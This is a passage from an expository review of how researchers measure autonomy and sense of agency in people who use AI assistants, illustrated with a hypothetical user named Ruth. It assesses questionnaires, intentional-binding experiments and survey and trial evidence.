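Going from 3 statements to 20 makes *k* about 6.7, which raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.87. This is consistent with *The influence of job content and autonomy on psychological well-being*, which reports that alpha is usually above 0.80 for Ryff's subscales. The same paper also reports that the six-part structure often fits only marginally outside the settings where Ryff developed it. In Spain, *Profiles of Psychological Well-being and Coping Strategies among University Students* left the autonomy statements out of its analysis because earlier studies had found a better fit with four of the six parts. An evaluator would need the long version and would have to check that its autonomy statements correlate with one another in each language.

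### Control over outcomes and over work

*Locus of control* is the extent to which people believe they can control what happens to them. People with an internal locus think their lives depend mostly on what they do, while people with an external locus attribute more to circumstances. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a belief about one's control over getting the outcomes one wants, which is different from acting willingly. If Ruth's manager pays a bonus for weekend work, Ruth knows how to get the money, but she may resent working weekends to earn it.

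The assistant could raise or lower this score. After it helps Ruth pay off her debts, she may conclude that her finances depend on her own actions, or on a program she doesn't understand. Her score would partly depend on whether she thinks of the assistant as her own tool or as an outside force.

James Breaugh's 1985 work autonomy scales measure how much control a job gives people over the methods they use, the schedule of their work, and the criteria by which others judge it. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) lists them among the instruments that might be adapted for older people who use AI agents.

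These scales would be useful if Ruth's employer made her use the assistant. If the assistant dictated the wording of her emails, she would have less control over her methods. If it also decided which customer she answered first, she would lose control over her schedule, and if her manager started judging her by its log of response times, she might lose control over the criteria for judging her work. An evaluator could partly check her answers by asking colleagues in the same job. But if Ruth chooses to let the assistant write everything, she still controls her methods, even if she never uses her own again. The scales also don't cover her debts or her relationship.

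### The Sense of Agency Scale

To measure people's general belief that they control their own mind, body and immediate surroundings, Tapal and colleagues wrote 36 statements and had 236 Israeli students rate them from 1 to 7. They kept 13, partly based on those ratings. The 13 statements fell into two groups, positive agency (such as "I am in full control of what I do") and negative agency (such as "My actions just happen without my intention"). Reliability was 0.78 for positive agency and 0.76 for negative agency. *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (Bart, Wenke and Rieger, 2023) found the same two groups in German.

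The two groups of statements correlated at only −0.39, and Tapal and colleagues suggest that feeling in control and feeling helpless may be separate judgements. But one group contains all the favourable statements and the other all the unfavourable ones, so the wording problem that critics found in the BPNSFS could also explain part of the separation.

Most of the statements describe control so basic that Ruth would have no reason to change her answers. An assistant that plans her meals won't make her feel that her body moves by itself. She might agree less that she plans her behaviour from beginning to end. The statement about being an instrument in the hands of "somebody or something else" is also broad enough to include software. The statement closest to SDT, "I am the author of my actions", was related to both groups, and the researchers dropped it before their second study.

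The score could also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In the second study, of 408 adults, negative agency correlated at 0.35 with obsessive-compulsive symptoms after the researchers controlled for depression and for related beliefs such as locus of control.

### Intentional binding

These questionnaires all rely on self-report. *Intentional binding* is an attempt to measure the sense of agency without asking about it. When people deliberately cause something to happen, they tend to judge the action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Researchers treat the size of this underestimate as an implicit sign of the sense of agency.

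Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, uses the classic procedure, in which participants watch a clock hand and report where it was when something happened. Suppose Ruth takes part:

1. She presses a key, and nothing follows. On average she places the keypress 50 milliseconds too early.
2. She hears a tone that she didn't cause, and places it 20 milliseconds too late.
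3. She presses the key and it produces a tone 250 milliseconds later. She now places the keypress only 20 milliseconds too early, and the tone 10 milliseconds too early.
4. Compared with her baselines, the keypress has moved 30 milliseconds towards the tone and the tone has moved 30 milliseconds towards the keypress. Her binding score is 60 milliseconds.

In a simpler version, participants just estimate the length of the gap.

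Binding appeals to people who study automation because it has sometimes changed with the amount of help a computer gives. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a high level of assistance reduced people's sense of agency even though it helped them reach their goals. A satisfaction questionnaire might not have detected this reduction.

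The main objection is that binding may reflect perceived causality, whether or not anyone acted on purpose. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) found the same amount of binding with and without an intentional action in a virtual-reality experiment. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) found that voluntary and passive movements both produced shorter time estimates than an external event did, but voluntary movements did not shorten the estimates more than passive ones.

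Other evidence favours a role for intention. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the virtual-reality experiment with 26 people. Participants estimated the gap between the press and its outcome at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button themselves, and at 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it. The researchers had suspected that Suzuki and colleagues missed this difference because they mixed short and long gaps, which pulls estimates towards the average. But when Wiesing and Zimmermann mixed the gaps too, estimates were still shorter for deliberate presses, so it remains unclear why the studies conflict.

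Even if intention does cause binding, a more serious problem for an evaluator of AI assistants is that binding scores may not show whether someone made a decision or left it to a computer, which is what the evaluator most needs to know about Ruth. Didion and colleagues had people play a game in which the computer said "left" or "right" and a character then moved that way to win or lose points. In one condition, players chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked at random. Players mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they hadn't if the computer had picked, but their binding scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

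Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, offers a theoretical reason for this. Binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome, while authorship of a choice concerns the link between the choice and the person. Magicians can separate the two by steering a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels free to take any. Similarly, if the assistant steers Ruth towards one savings plan, her click still opens the account, so her binding score could be normal.

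The gaps in these experiments are also very short, from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, whereas Ruth may take weeks to decide about a loan. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although better performance usually goes with a stronger reported sense of agency. An evaluator could therefore mistake Ruth's growing skill with a tool for a loss of agency.

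### Testing whether someone can decide

None of these measures tests whether Ruth can still make a decision by herself. Doctors have had to develop such tests because in many countries an adult capable of deciding may refuse treatment. According to An's summary, medical ethics treats both inadequate understanding and control by other people as threats to a patient's autonomy.

A well-known example is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview that Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed in the 1990s. The interviewer explains the patient's illness and the proposed treatment, and the patient repeats the explanation in their own words. The patient then says whether they believe the explanation applies to them, compares the options, describes how each would affect their daily life, and states a choice. The interviewer rates the patient's understanding and reasoning,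 not whether the choice is wise. Tests of financial capacity work on the same principle, with tasks such as counting money, reading a bank statement and paying a bill.

Ruth would probably pass these tests easily in both January and December. Clinicians use them to find serious impairment, for instance from dementia, so most healthy adults score near the top and a moderate loss of skill wouldn't show. The interviewer also supplies the relevant facts, and Ruth may have stopped finding those herself.

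An evaluator could still borrow the format and make it harder. The test might give Ruth two unfamiliar loan offers and ask her to explain the terms, work out how each would affect her monthly budget, and defend a choice. Since people can delegate a task and stay autonomous, the test would have to separate deciding from carrying out a decision. Ruth should be allowed to use a calculator but not to have the assistant pick the loan.

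Such a test is similar to tests that measure people's performance after AI is withdrawn, and it could reveal a loss that Ruth hasn't noticed. But it couldn't show whether she acts willingly, since she could reason flawlessly about a loan that her partner is forcing her to take.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose that an evaluator gives Ruth several of these instruments in December.

| What the evaluator measures | Ruth's situation | Her result |
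|---|---|---|
| Felt volition (BPNSFS, autonomy satisfaction) | She likes her decisions and feels free in making them | High |
| Resistance to social pressure (Ryff's subscale) | She drops an opinion as soon as her partner or manager objects | Low |
| Control over her job (work autonomy scales) | Her employer lets her work as she likes | High |
| Unaided competence (a hard test about loans) | She can't compare two offers without the assistant | Low |

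All four results can be correct, because they describe different things about her.

Real data also show that related measures can correlate only weakly. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, had 78 people press keys that produced tones, rate how confident they were that they had caused them, and complete a locus of control questionnaire. No correlation between binding, the ratings and locus of control was stronger than 0.21 or statistically significant. The researchers planned the study to detect correlations of 0.3 or more, so it could have missed weaker ones. It was also fairly obvious who had caused the tones, which may have made the ratings less informative. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, found little research that connects autonomy scales with binding.

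Many people can be like Ruth even when two qualities are clearly correlated. In Tapal and colleagues' second study, positive agency correlated at −0.35 with an external locus of control, after correction for random error. If both qualities are normally distributed, about 39% of people with an above-average sense of positive agency have a more external locus of control than average.

A score report that gives only "autonomy: 3.9" is therefore nearly useless. It should name the construct, the instrument and the area of life, as in "autonomy satisfaction in decisions about money, BPNSFS, 3.9 out of 5". Otherwise a regulator could easily mistake a measure of how free users feel for evidence that they can manage without the product.

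Averaging the measures into one index would make this worse. If an assistant raised felt volition and lowered unaided competence by equal amounts, the index wouldn't change. Evaluators can't use a questionnaire to determine whether that trade is acceptable, so they should decide before the trial which losses they would not accept in exchange for gains on other measures.

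## Do autonomy scales work when the questions are about AI?

Most of the questionnaires described so far are about Ruth's life, her money or her job, so the evaluator has to work out how the assistant affected her answers. Some researchers instead write questions about the technology itself. Ruth would then rate whether the assistant "gives me more freedom to do what really interests me".

This small edit makes the question harder for Ruth to answer. She knows better than anyone how free she feels, but to say whether the assistant has made her freer, she has to guess what her life would have been like without it. Her answer may depend a good deal on whether she likes the product. But her new manager should affect the score less, because she is supposed to leave out whatever the assistant didn't cause.

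The edit also removes a comparison group, because people who have no assistant can't rate what it does to their freedom. Ruth couldn't have rated it in January either, before she had used it. A trial with such statements can therefore compare assistants only with one another. Users who quit because they felt controlled may also drop out of later surveys, which would raise the average without anyone becoming more autonomous.

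### METUX and its spheres

Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) developed METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), a framework for such questions, in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*. They point out that "autonomy support" could mean letting people customise a program or giving someone with impaired vision a self-driving car, so METUX separates several *spheres of experience*, five of which concern the individual user.

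| Sphere | What it covers | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Deciding to get the technology | Whether she wanted the assistant or her employer made her install it |
| Interface | Operating it | Whether she can set the length and tone of its answers |
| Task | One thing it lets people do | Having it draft a monthly budget |
| Behaviour | The wider activity that the task serves | Managing her money |
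| Life | Life overall, including everything beyond the technology | Whether she spends her time as she wants to |

A sixth sphere, society, includes people who don't use the technology at all.

Each of the five individual spheres has its own questionnaire. The adoption questionnaire asks about people's reasons for starting to use the technology and how competent they expect to be with it. The other four are the Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction (TENS) scales. The Center for Self-Determination Theory publishes all five on its *METUX Scales* page, on the same terms as its other questionnaires.

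Peters and colleagues separated the spheres because a technology can satisfy a need in one sphere and frustrate it in another. In their example, someone becomes very good at using calendar software but feels no more autonomous about their time, and may even feel overwhelmed by seeing every appointment on one screen. A technology can also have no measurable effect on the wider spheres. For example, an excellent egg timer may make someone feel more capable as a cook without changing how satisfied they are with life.

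### Good controls and lost evenings

Suppose Ruth can turn off her AI assistant's reminders, shorten its answers and make it offer three suggestions instead of one. She strongly agrees that she can customise it to suit her needs, so she scores 6.5 out of 7 for autonomy satisfaction on the interface scale. She also consults it forty times a day and checks every message to her partner with it. She used to paint in the evenings, but now she spends them talking to the assistant and wishes she didn't. On the life scale, she agrees that the assistant makes it harder to find time for what matters to her, and she scores 5.5 for autonomy frustration. A developer who used only the interface scale would conclude that the assistant was good for her autonomy.

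Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres*, looked for people like this. They revised the four TENS scales to separate satisfaction from frustration, and in their second study 1,221 people rated Facebook, TikTok, or a university learning platform (Blackboard or Moodle). Among TikTok users, 9% scored above the midpoint both on autonomy satisfaction with the interface and on autonomy frustration in life, compared with 5% of Facebook users, 5% of Blackboard users and 3% of Moodle users.

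Some of these people may have agreed with every item, which would put them above the midpoint on both scales. Moodle's 3% gives a rough idea of how common that is, since few students are likely to overuse a site for handing in coursework. TikTok's figure is three times as high, although it represents fewer than 30 people.

The same study suggests that companies can't rely on their usual measures to find these users. Star ratings correlated at 0.45 with autonomy satisfaction in the interface sphere, but only at −0.19 with autonomy frustration in the life sphere. How often people used a technology was almost unrelated to how it affected their needs in life. A company that tracks ratings and usage could therefore learn much more about its interface than about whether people like Ruth have lost their evenings.

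The narrower scales, for the interface, task and behaviour spheres, also have sample statements about autonomy that mostly concern options and customisation. SDT distinguishes having options from acting willingly, and only Burnell and colleagues' sample statements for the life sphere are about doing what interests or matters to the user. Peters and colleagues call the three needs safe targets for design because nobody can feel "too willing" to act. That may be true of willingness, but Ruth could easily have more settings than she needs.

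### One scale for many technologies

Moradbakhti, Leichtmann and Mara (2024) wanted a single short scale that would suit any technology. In *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use*, they started with 85 statements in German, interviewed experts and lay people about them, and eventually kept 12. Three concern autonomy, three concern competence, and six concern relatedness, which is split into closeness to other people and closeness to the technology itself, since someone may feel attached to a companion robot.

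Four studies with 821 people tested the scale. The table gives the reliability of the autonomy score as omega, an estimate similar to alpha.

| Technology | What participants did | People | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking chatbot | Watched a video of it | 355 | 0.90 |
| Exoskeleton for factory work | Wore it in a laboratory | 120 | 0.66 |
| Voice assistant | Got help from it in a virtual-reality game | 124 | 0.86 |
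| Rehabilitation robot | Watched a video of it | 222 | 0.87 |

Seven in ten participants had only seen the technology in a video, so their ratings reflect how free they imagined they would feel. The rest had used it for a single session. The results provide little evidence of how the scale would work for someone who has used an assistant for a year.

Researchers also can't yet use the scale to rank products, because across the first three studies it reached metric but not scalar invariance. If a chatbot averaged 3.8 and an exoskeleton 3.4, the gap might only mean that people read the statements differently for each. Two chatbots are much more alike, so comparing their averages may be safe, but that needs to be tested first.

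A more serious problem for detecting erosion is that autonomy scores tend to rise with enthusiasm for the product. In the banking study, autonomy correlated at 0.64 with people's intention to use the chatbot and at 0.68 with their expectation that it would make them more effective. Moradbakhti and colleagues count this in the scale's favour, because SDT predicts that people will want to use technologies that satisfy their needs. But people who can't manage without an assistant also intend to keep using it, so scores could be high among the users an evaluator is most worried about.

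They suggest that developers respond to a low autonomy score by improving customisation and personalisation. That might be good advice for a banking app, but when an assistant already anticipates what Ruth wants, more personalised help could add to the erosion that Andriella and colleagues attribute to over-assistance.

### Asking Chinese students about AI tools

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Applying and validating the METUX model in Chinese higher education*, translated the METUX scales and gave them to 320 students who used AI tools such as DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi. The scales for adoption, behaviour and life worked reasonably well, but the interface and task scales did not. Alpha was 0.61 for autonomy in the interface sphere and 0.02 for competence in the task sphere, so the students' answers to the four competence statements were, on average, almost uncorrelated.

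The failures occurred in subscales that mixed favourable and unfavourable statements, even though the researchers had reverse-scored the unfavourable ones. They rewrote the unfavourable statements as favourable ones, for example changing a statement about finding the controls confusing to one about finding them clear. Among 189 new students, alpha rose to 0.88 for interface autonomy and 0.86 for task competence.

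The new wording can raise alpha without measuring autonomy any better, because students who tend to agree with whatever they read will answer a set of favourable statements very consistently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewording may also have narrowed the range of experiences the scales cover. They removed the wording about difficulty, which an evaluator looking for harm would want to keep.

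The result for autonomy in the task sphere was even odder. All four of its statements were unfavourable and the researchers left them unchanged, yet answers became much less consistent, with alpha falling from 0.88 in the first sample to 0.63 in the second. Mixed wording within the subscale can't explain the drop. The second sample was smaller and mostly female, and the surrounding statements were now all favourable, which may have led some students to misread these four.

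The study is useful because it tested the statements on people who use AI. But each student answered only once, so it can't show whether scores are stable over time. It also treated AI tools as one category. A student who has a tool explain a theorem may feel a very different amount of autonomy from one who has it write an entire essay.

### Losing autonomy and losing control

Moradbakhti and colleagues define autonomy as a feeling of control over one's own decisions and actions, but SDT distinguishes autonomy from control because people can give up control willingly. In *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026) developed a separate scale for each loss and tested both in surveys about technologies that take over a task completely. Perceived loss of autonomy mattered more when the technology did people's shopping, and perceived loss of personal control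 when it drove their car.

Their explanation is that shopping is a meaningful activity while driving is mainly a useful one. On this view, Ruth would feel a loss of autonomy if the assistant chose her partner's birthday present, but if it parked her car she would mind only the loss of control. This is plausible, but driving is also more dangerous than shopping, which could make people care more about control in a car. Surveys about more activities, including safe but merely useful ones, would help to separate the two explanations.

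These scales address the worry that autonomy is eroding more directly than the others do, because their questions are about losing it. They still depend on people noticing the loss.

### What people do with AI

Other researchers ask people what they do with AI instead of how free they feel. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item scale developed in six studies with 1,341 people. Five items, such as "I often look at the sources of AI content before I rely on it", concern verification. The rest concern how motivated people are to understand how AI produces its answers and how much they reflect on its wider effects.

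Unlike the other scales, this one has been tested against performance. Lau and colleagues had 191 adults judge 12 statements presented by a chatbot, half of them true. For each statement, the chatbot gave a link to a relevant page, a link to an irrelevant page, a broken link or no link. Participants answered "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". People who scored one point higher on the five-point scale got about 7 percentage points more of the answers right, which is less than one extra statement out of 12. The scale accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy.

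Part of this small advantage may come from confidence. "Unsure" counted as a wrong answer, so someone who guessed every time would get about half the statements right, instead of none for admitting they didn't know. Lau and colleagues report that people with higher scores were less likely to answer "unsure" when the chatbot gave no useful source. But the verification items also predicted accuracy when the link led to the evidence, which suggests that some of the advantage came from checking.

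Among 376 people, the scale had no reliable association with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, although the researchers had expected one. They argue afterwards that many people already know the puzzles, and 83% of the participants did solve at least two of the four. That explanation may be right, but the fact-checking task is still the main evidence that the scale reflects how well people judge what AI tells them.

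People who scored higher on the scale for checking AI carefully did not report being less dependent on it. Scores were unrelated to self-reported AI dependency in one sample (−0.01) and slightly positively related to it in another (0.19). Ruth, for example, could verify every figure the assistant gives her and still be unable to start a budget without it.

Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, found much the same. Their Generative AI Reliance Types Scale has 20 statements, and 382 undergraduates at an American university rated them. It distinguishes four types of reliance:

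- **Strategic:** planning how to use AI and evaluating its output.
- **Instrumental:** handing over limited jobs such as rephrasing a sentence.
- **Dependent:** accepting what AI writes by default.
- **Dialogic:** developing ideas in conversation with AI.

Scores on the statements about evaluating output correlated at −0.09 with dependent reliance, so students who checked AI output more were only slightly less likely to let AI do the writing.

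Hossain and Nawmi also interviewed 14 students with high, middling and low scores, and examined whether their descriptions of their work matched the statements. Interviews can reveal that students misunderstand a question, but they still rely on the students' own accounts. The study's writing outcomes are self-reported too, since students rated statements about using AI to achieve them. Hossain and Nawmi expected dependent students to report *high* confidence in their AI-assisted writing, because the questions don't cover how well they write without AI. Similarly, if Ruth depended heavily on her assistant, she might still feel very effective.

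The scale has an advantage over the technology scales because it reached scalar invariance between men and women, between first-generation students and others, and between science and non-science students. Researchers can therefore compare these groups' average scores. Hossain and Nawmi found no evidence of scalar invariance for any of the four similar instruments they reviewed.

Neither scale measures autonomy as SDT defines it, so an evaluator would also have to ask whether users rely on AI willingly.

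### Home-made items

Although many autonomy scales exist, researchers often adapt their statements or write new ones. Moradbakhti and colleagues say they developed a new scale because studies of chatbots and cars had each altered existing questionnaires differently, which made the results hard to compare. Bennett and colleagues' review describes similar confusion in human–computer interaction, and Glawe and colleagues found only 22 studies of autonomy and agency in people who work with robots. Pooling such results would often mean averaging measures of different things.

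Individual changes to a questionnaire can look reasonable. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) examines how computer science students respond to tutors they believe to be human or AI. For autonomy, the researchers took a six-item questionnaire about instructors and replaced "instructor" with "tutor". For relatedness, they dropped the statements about fellow students, and for competence they dropped a statement about being told by others that one is good at the work. These changes make sense for a session with a single tutor.

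The autonomy questionnaire measures how far students think the tutor *supports* their autonomy, not how autonomous they feel. Replacing "instructor" with "AI tutor" can also change what a statement means. In the original, for instance, students rate whether the instructor tries to understand how they see things. A student might give an AI tutor a low rating because it ignored her approach, or because she doesn't believe software can understand anything. A difference in ratings between human and AI tutors could then reflect students' beliefs about machines more than the tutoring they received.

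Statements written from scratch leave even more room for error. Suppose a company asks users how much they agree that the assistant offers useful options, that they can change its settings, and that it helps them get things done. Most satisfied users will agree with all three. Alpha might well be 0.85, but that would only show that users answered the three items similarly. The company could then announce an autonomy score of 4.4 out of 5 without having asked whether users felt pressured or whose decisions they were carrying out.

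Companies may still need new statements, because the standard ones don't cover things like accepting a suggestion without reading it. They could include an unchanged standard scale in the same survey, so others can see how the new score relates to a familiar one. They should also ask a few users to explain aloud what each statement means to them. When Zhang and colleagues did this with eight students, the students had trouble seeing how statements about closeness and belonging applied to their use of AI tools. The researchers removed those statements from three of the scales before surveying anyone else.

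## What have studies found when they measured autonomy in AI users?

Researchers have mostly asked AI users about autonomy in one-off surveys and in experiments that last an hour or two. In the surveys, people who trust AI or think they benefit from it tend to report more autonomy. The experiments show that people notice when a system takes away their choices. Neither kind of study follows people long enough to show how a year of AI advice would affect their autonomy. Some randomised trials have followed chatbot users for three or four weeks, but they mainly measured outcomes such as loneliness and attachment.

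### Surveys taken once

The survey results are fairly encouraging. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* summarizes earlier research in which students whose learning environment included AI reported greater satisfaction of their needs for autonomy and competence, with much smaller gains in relatedness. Students surveyed in *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) reported that AI tools gave them the most relief from competence frustration, moderate gains in autonomy satisfaction and the smallest gains in relatedness. Users interviewed in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) also said that AI had made them more capable.

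*From AI use to positive functioning* (Watermann, Lermer and Kubowitsch, 2026) surveyed 379 employees who used AI at work, most of whom were young and had little work experience. Employees who used AI to solve problems tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more reported more autonomy. The link between AI use and autonomy therefore depends on trust, which is a weaker result than finding that heavier users feel more autonomous.

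Trusting an assistant might make people feel freer, but people who already feel free could also be more likely to trust it. An employee who already decides how to do her job can use AI when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't, which gives her good reasons to trust it. Some people may also just like AI and rate everything about it favourably, as may have happened in Moradbakhti and colleagues' study of a banking chatbot.

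A survey of current users also leaves out people who have stopped using the AI. Suppose 100 employees try an assistant that has no effect on anyone's autonomy. Half score 4 out of 5 for autonomy at work and half score 3. If 25 of the lower scorers stop using the assistant because they resent being told what to do, the remaining users average 3.67 and those who stopped average 3. A survey would find that users felt considerably more autonomous than non-users, even though the assistant had not made anyone feel more autonomous.

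Watermann and colleagues also found that autonomy satisfaction was not associated with well-being at work or with engagement. This result fits poorly with SDT and contrasts with the clear link between autonomy and life satisfaction in Chen and colleagues' student samples. Using AI may be too small a part of the working day to matter much, or the scores may have reflected approval of the tool more than autonomy. The explanation could also be statistical. People who score high on one need usually score high on the others, so including all three needs in a model can make it hard to detect what autonomy contributes by itself. Until researchers know why the association was missing, a company shouldn't assume that high autonomy scores for its AI tool mean that its employees are doing well.

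### Taking choices away

Experiments can show what causes a change in autonomy scores. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble. At the end of each video, participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action that would prevent a crash. They always saw six actions, but for three of the four groups a simulated AI system greyed out some of them, leaving four, two or one to click. In the first nine videos the correct action was always available, so people with a single option couldn't choose wrongly.

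These people made better and faster decisions than the other groups. But they felt less autonomous than people with two, four or six options, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six. Two options seem to have been nearly as good as six, which fits SDT's claim that autonomy doesn't depend on how many options people have.

Faas and colleagues asked about autonomy after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth rounds, and they report that the effect grew over time. Their estimates, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how it grew:

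| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Six options | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |
| Gap | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The gap between the groups doubled by the fifth round and then stopped growing, so the experiment doesn't show a steady decline that someone could extrapolate to months of use. The gap grew early on mostly because people with six options felt freer, and less because people with one option felt less free. The restricted group's score had barely changed by the ninth round and fell clearly only after the tenth, when none of the actions could save the drone. An evaluator who measured only the restricted group, before and after, would probably have concluded that the system was harmless until the final crash.

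The autonomy score came from two statements, one about being too restricted by the available actions to make one's own decisions. Someone with five of six buttons greyed out would agree with that almost by definition, so the result partly confirms that participants noticed the buttons were disabled. The other statement was about being able to decide independently how to prevent crashes, which is close to competence. This may explain why, among people who had a choice, those who scored a point higher on autonomy made about 5 percentage points more correct decisions. Participants were told after every round whether they had saved the drone, so those who kept saving it had good reason to feel that they could prevent crashes. Other experiments use even fewer questions to measure autonomy. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), which tested AI interviewers, measured it by asking whether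 a feature gave people a greater sense of control.

Still, other work supports the main finding. Faas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who always received AI support performed better but felt less autonomous than people who could choose each time whether to see it. They also describe loan officers whose job had shrunk to entering data into an AI system and passing on its decisions. Some began manipulating the data to regain influence over the outcome.

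Ruth's assistant rarely restricts her so openly. No button turns grey, and she can always ignore its advice about her loan. The drone experiment is good evidence that even two crude statements can detect a restriction people can see, but it doesn't test whether they would detect the influence of advice that people never refuse, although they could.

### A true null or a ceiling effect?

In a second experiment, *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), 36 couples discussed personal questions with the help of one of three chatbots. The first only asked the questions. The second added warmth, explanations and choices. The third did all of this and also prompted partners to support each other. Afterwards, participants rated how well the chatbot had supported each of their three needs.

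The two more elaborate chatbots scored higher than the basic one for supporting competence and relatedness, but the difference for autonomy support was not significant (*p* = 0.23). The average autonomy support score was 5.69 out of 7, and 56% of participants gave a score of 6 or more.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their design preserved autonomy even though it gave couples a lot of structure. The most elaborate chatbot could easily have felt pushy, since couples spent 108 minutes with it on average, compared with 42 for the basic one. The study didn't find a difference in autonomy between the chatbots, but it was too small to rule one out. Each chatbot had only 24 users, and with groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two chatbots only if the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, or almost a full point on this scale. The real sensitivity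 was probably lower, because partners who share a conversation are likely to give similar ratings. The study could easily have missed a loss of half a point.

The high scores also suggest a *ceiling effect*, in which people answer so close to the top of a scale that it can't register an improvement. Many participants had little room to give the elaborate chatbots a higher score than the basic one, even if those chatbots supported autonomy better. A large loss would still have shown up, because the average was more than four points above the bottom of the scale. The extra guidance is therefore unlikely to have badly damaged autonomy support, but the experiment can't rule out a modest loss or a gain. To show that the chatbots were equally good, the researchers would have needed to choose in advance the largest difference they would tolerate and recruit enough couples to show that the real difference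 was smaller.

The chatbots may also really have been alike in this respect. They all asked volunteers the same main questions and let them answer however they liked. To test whether the autonomy statements work, an evaluator could add a deliberately controlling chatbot, such as one that insisted on an answer before moving on. If its scores were no lower than the others', the statements would probably be at fault.

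One session may be too short for people's sense of autonomy to change much. Jiang and colleagues also measured the couples' autonomous motivation for sharing thoughts and feelings, which was already high beforehand (5.91 out of 7) and didn't change significantly. They contrast this with health programmes, where autonomous motivation and need satisfaction usually rise only after several months. *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* similarly argues that a chatbot's immediate feedback can quickly make students feel more competent, while autonomy depends more on teachers and on how a course is organised.

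### Three years of surveys in six countries

Researchers in Finland ran longer surveys, questioning the same people in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in the autumns of 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Use of Health and Well-Being Technology, Basic Psychological Needs* (Heiskari, 2026) used all three waves to study fitness trackers, smart rings, and health and coaching apps. The first wave had 8,806 participants, and 53% of them also answered the third.

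The survey measured autonomy frustration with three statements adapted from the METUX scale for the life sphere, including "The new technologies intrude in my life". Heiskari expected people who used health technology more to report less frustration, but they reported slightly more (β = 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.10). When use was one standard deviation higher, frustration was 0.06 standard deviations higher, or about a quarter of a point on a scale from 3 to 21. An effect that small would matter little to any one person, and only a very large survey could detect it.

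The analysis compares each person with themselves in other years, which rules out stable differences such as personality as an explanation for the result, but not temporary changes. For example, someone whose doctor warned them about their blood pressure might buy a fitness watch and also start to feel that technology was running their life.

Heiskari found no evidence that heavier use of health technology in one year predicted more autonomy frustration in the next, as would be expected if the harm built up slowly. Average frustration fell from 8.50 to 7.61 over the two years, while use rose slightly. These results count against the idea that health technology slowly erodes users' sense of autonomy in general, at least by enough to show up in their responses to three short statements.

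The results are less informative about AI assistants. The survey measured how much people used wearables and health apps, some of which include AI features, but its statements about frustration covered new technologies in general. A respondent could agree that technology intrudes in her life because of her work phone, without thinking about her watch.

The most puzzling result is Heiskari's finding that people who felt more positive about being users of new technology reported more autonomy frustration. This feeling accounted for about 86% of the link between health technology use and autonomy frustration. *Technological identity and basic psychological needs in the use of new technologies* had already found that people who identified more with technology users reported more relatedness but less autonomy and competence. Both studies draw on the same six-country samples, so their agreement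 isn't independent confirmation.

Heiskari suggests that keen users feel pressure to keep up with each other and with the latest devices. Another plausible explanation is a tendency to agree with survey statements, which also complicates BPNSFS scores. Agreeing with the sample statements about identity, frustration and relatedness raises the score on each measure, so someone who became more inclined to agree from one survey to the next would score higher on all three.

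### Trials lasting several weeks

Randomised trials that last for weeks come closest to the study that Ruth's case calls for, but none of the four described here lists a validated autonomy scale among its main outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared text and voice chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how readily a chatbot agreed with its users.

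| Trial | Participants and length | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on AI, problematic use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, three weeks | Loneliness, wish for company, seeing the chatbot as humanlike, effects on relationships, social health |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks | Appeal of the chatbot, attachment, reliance, emotional and social health, beliefs about AI |
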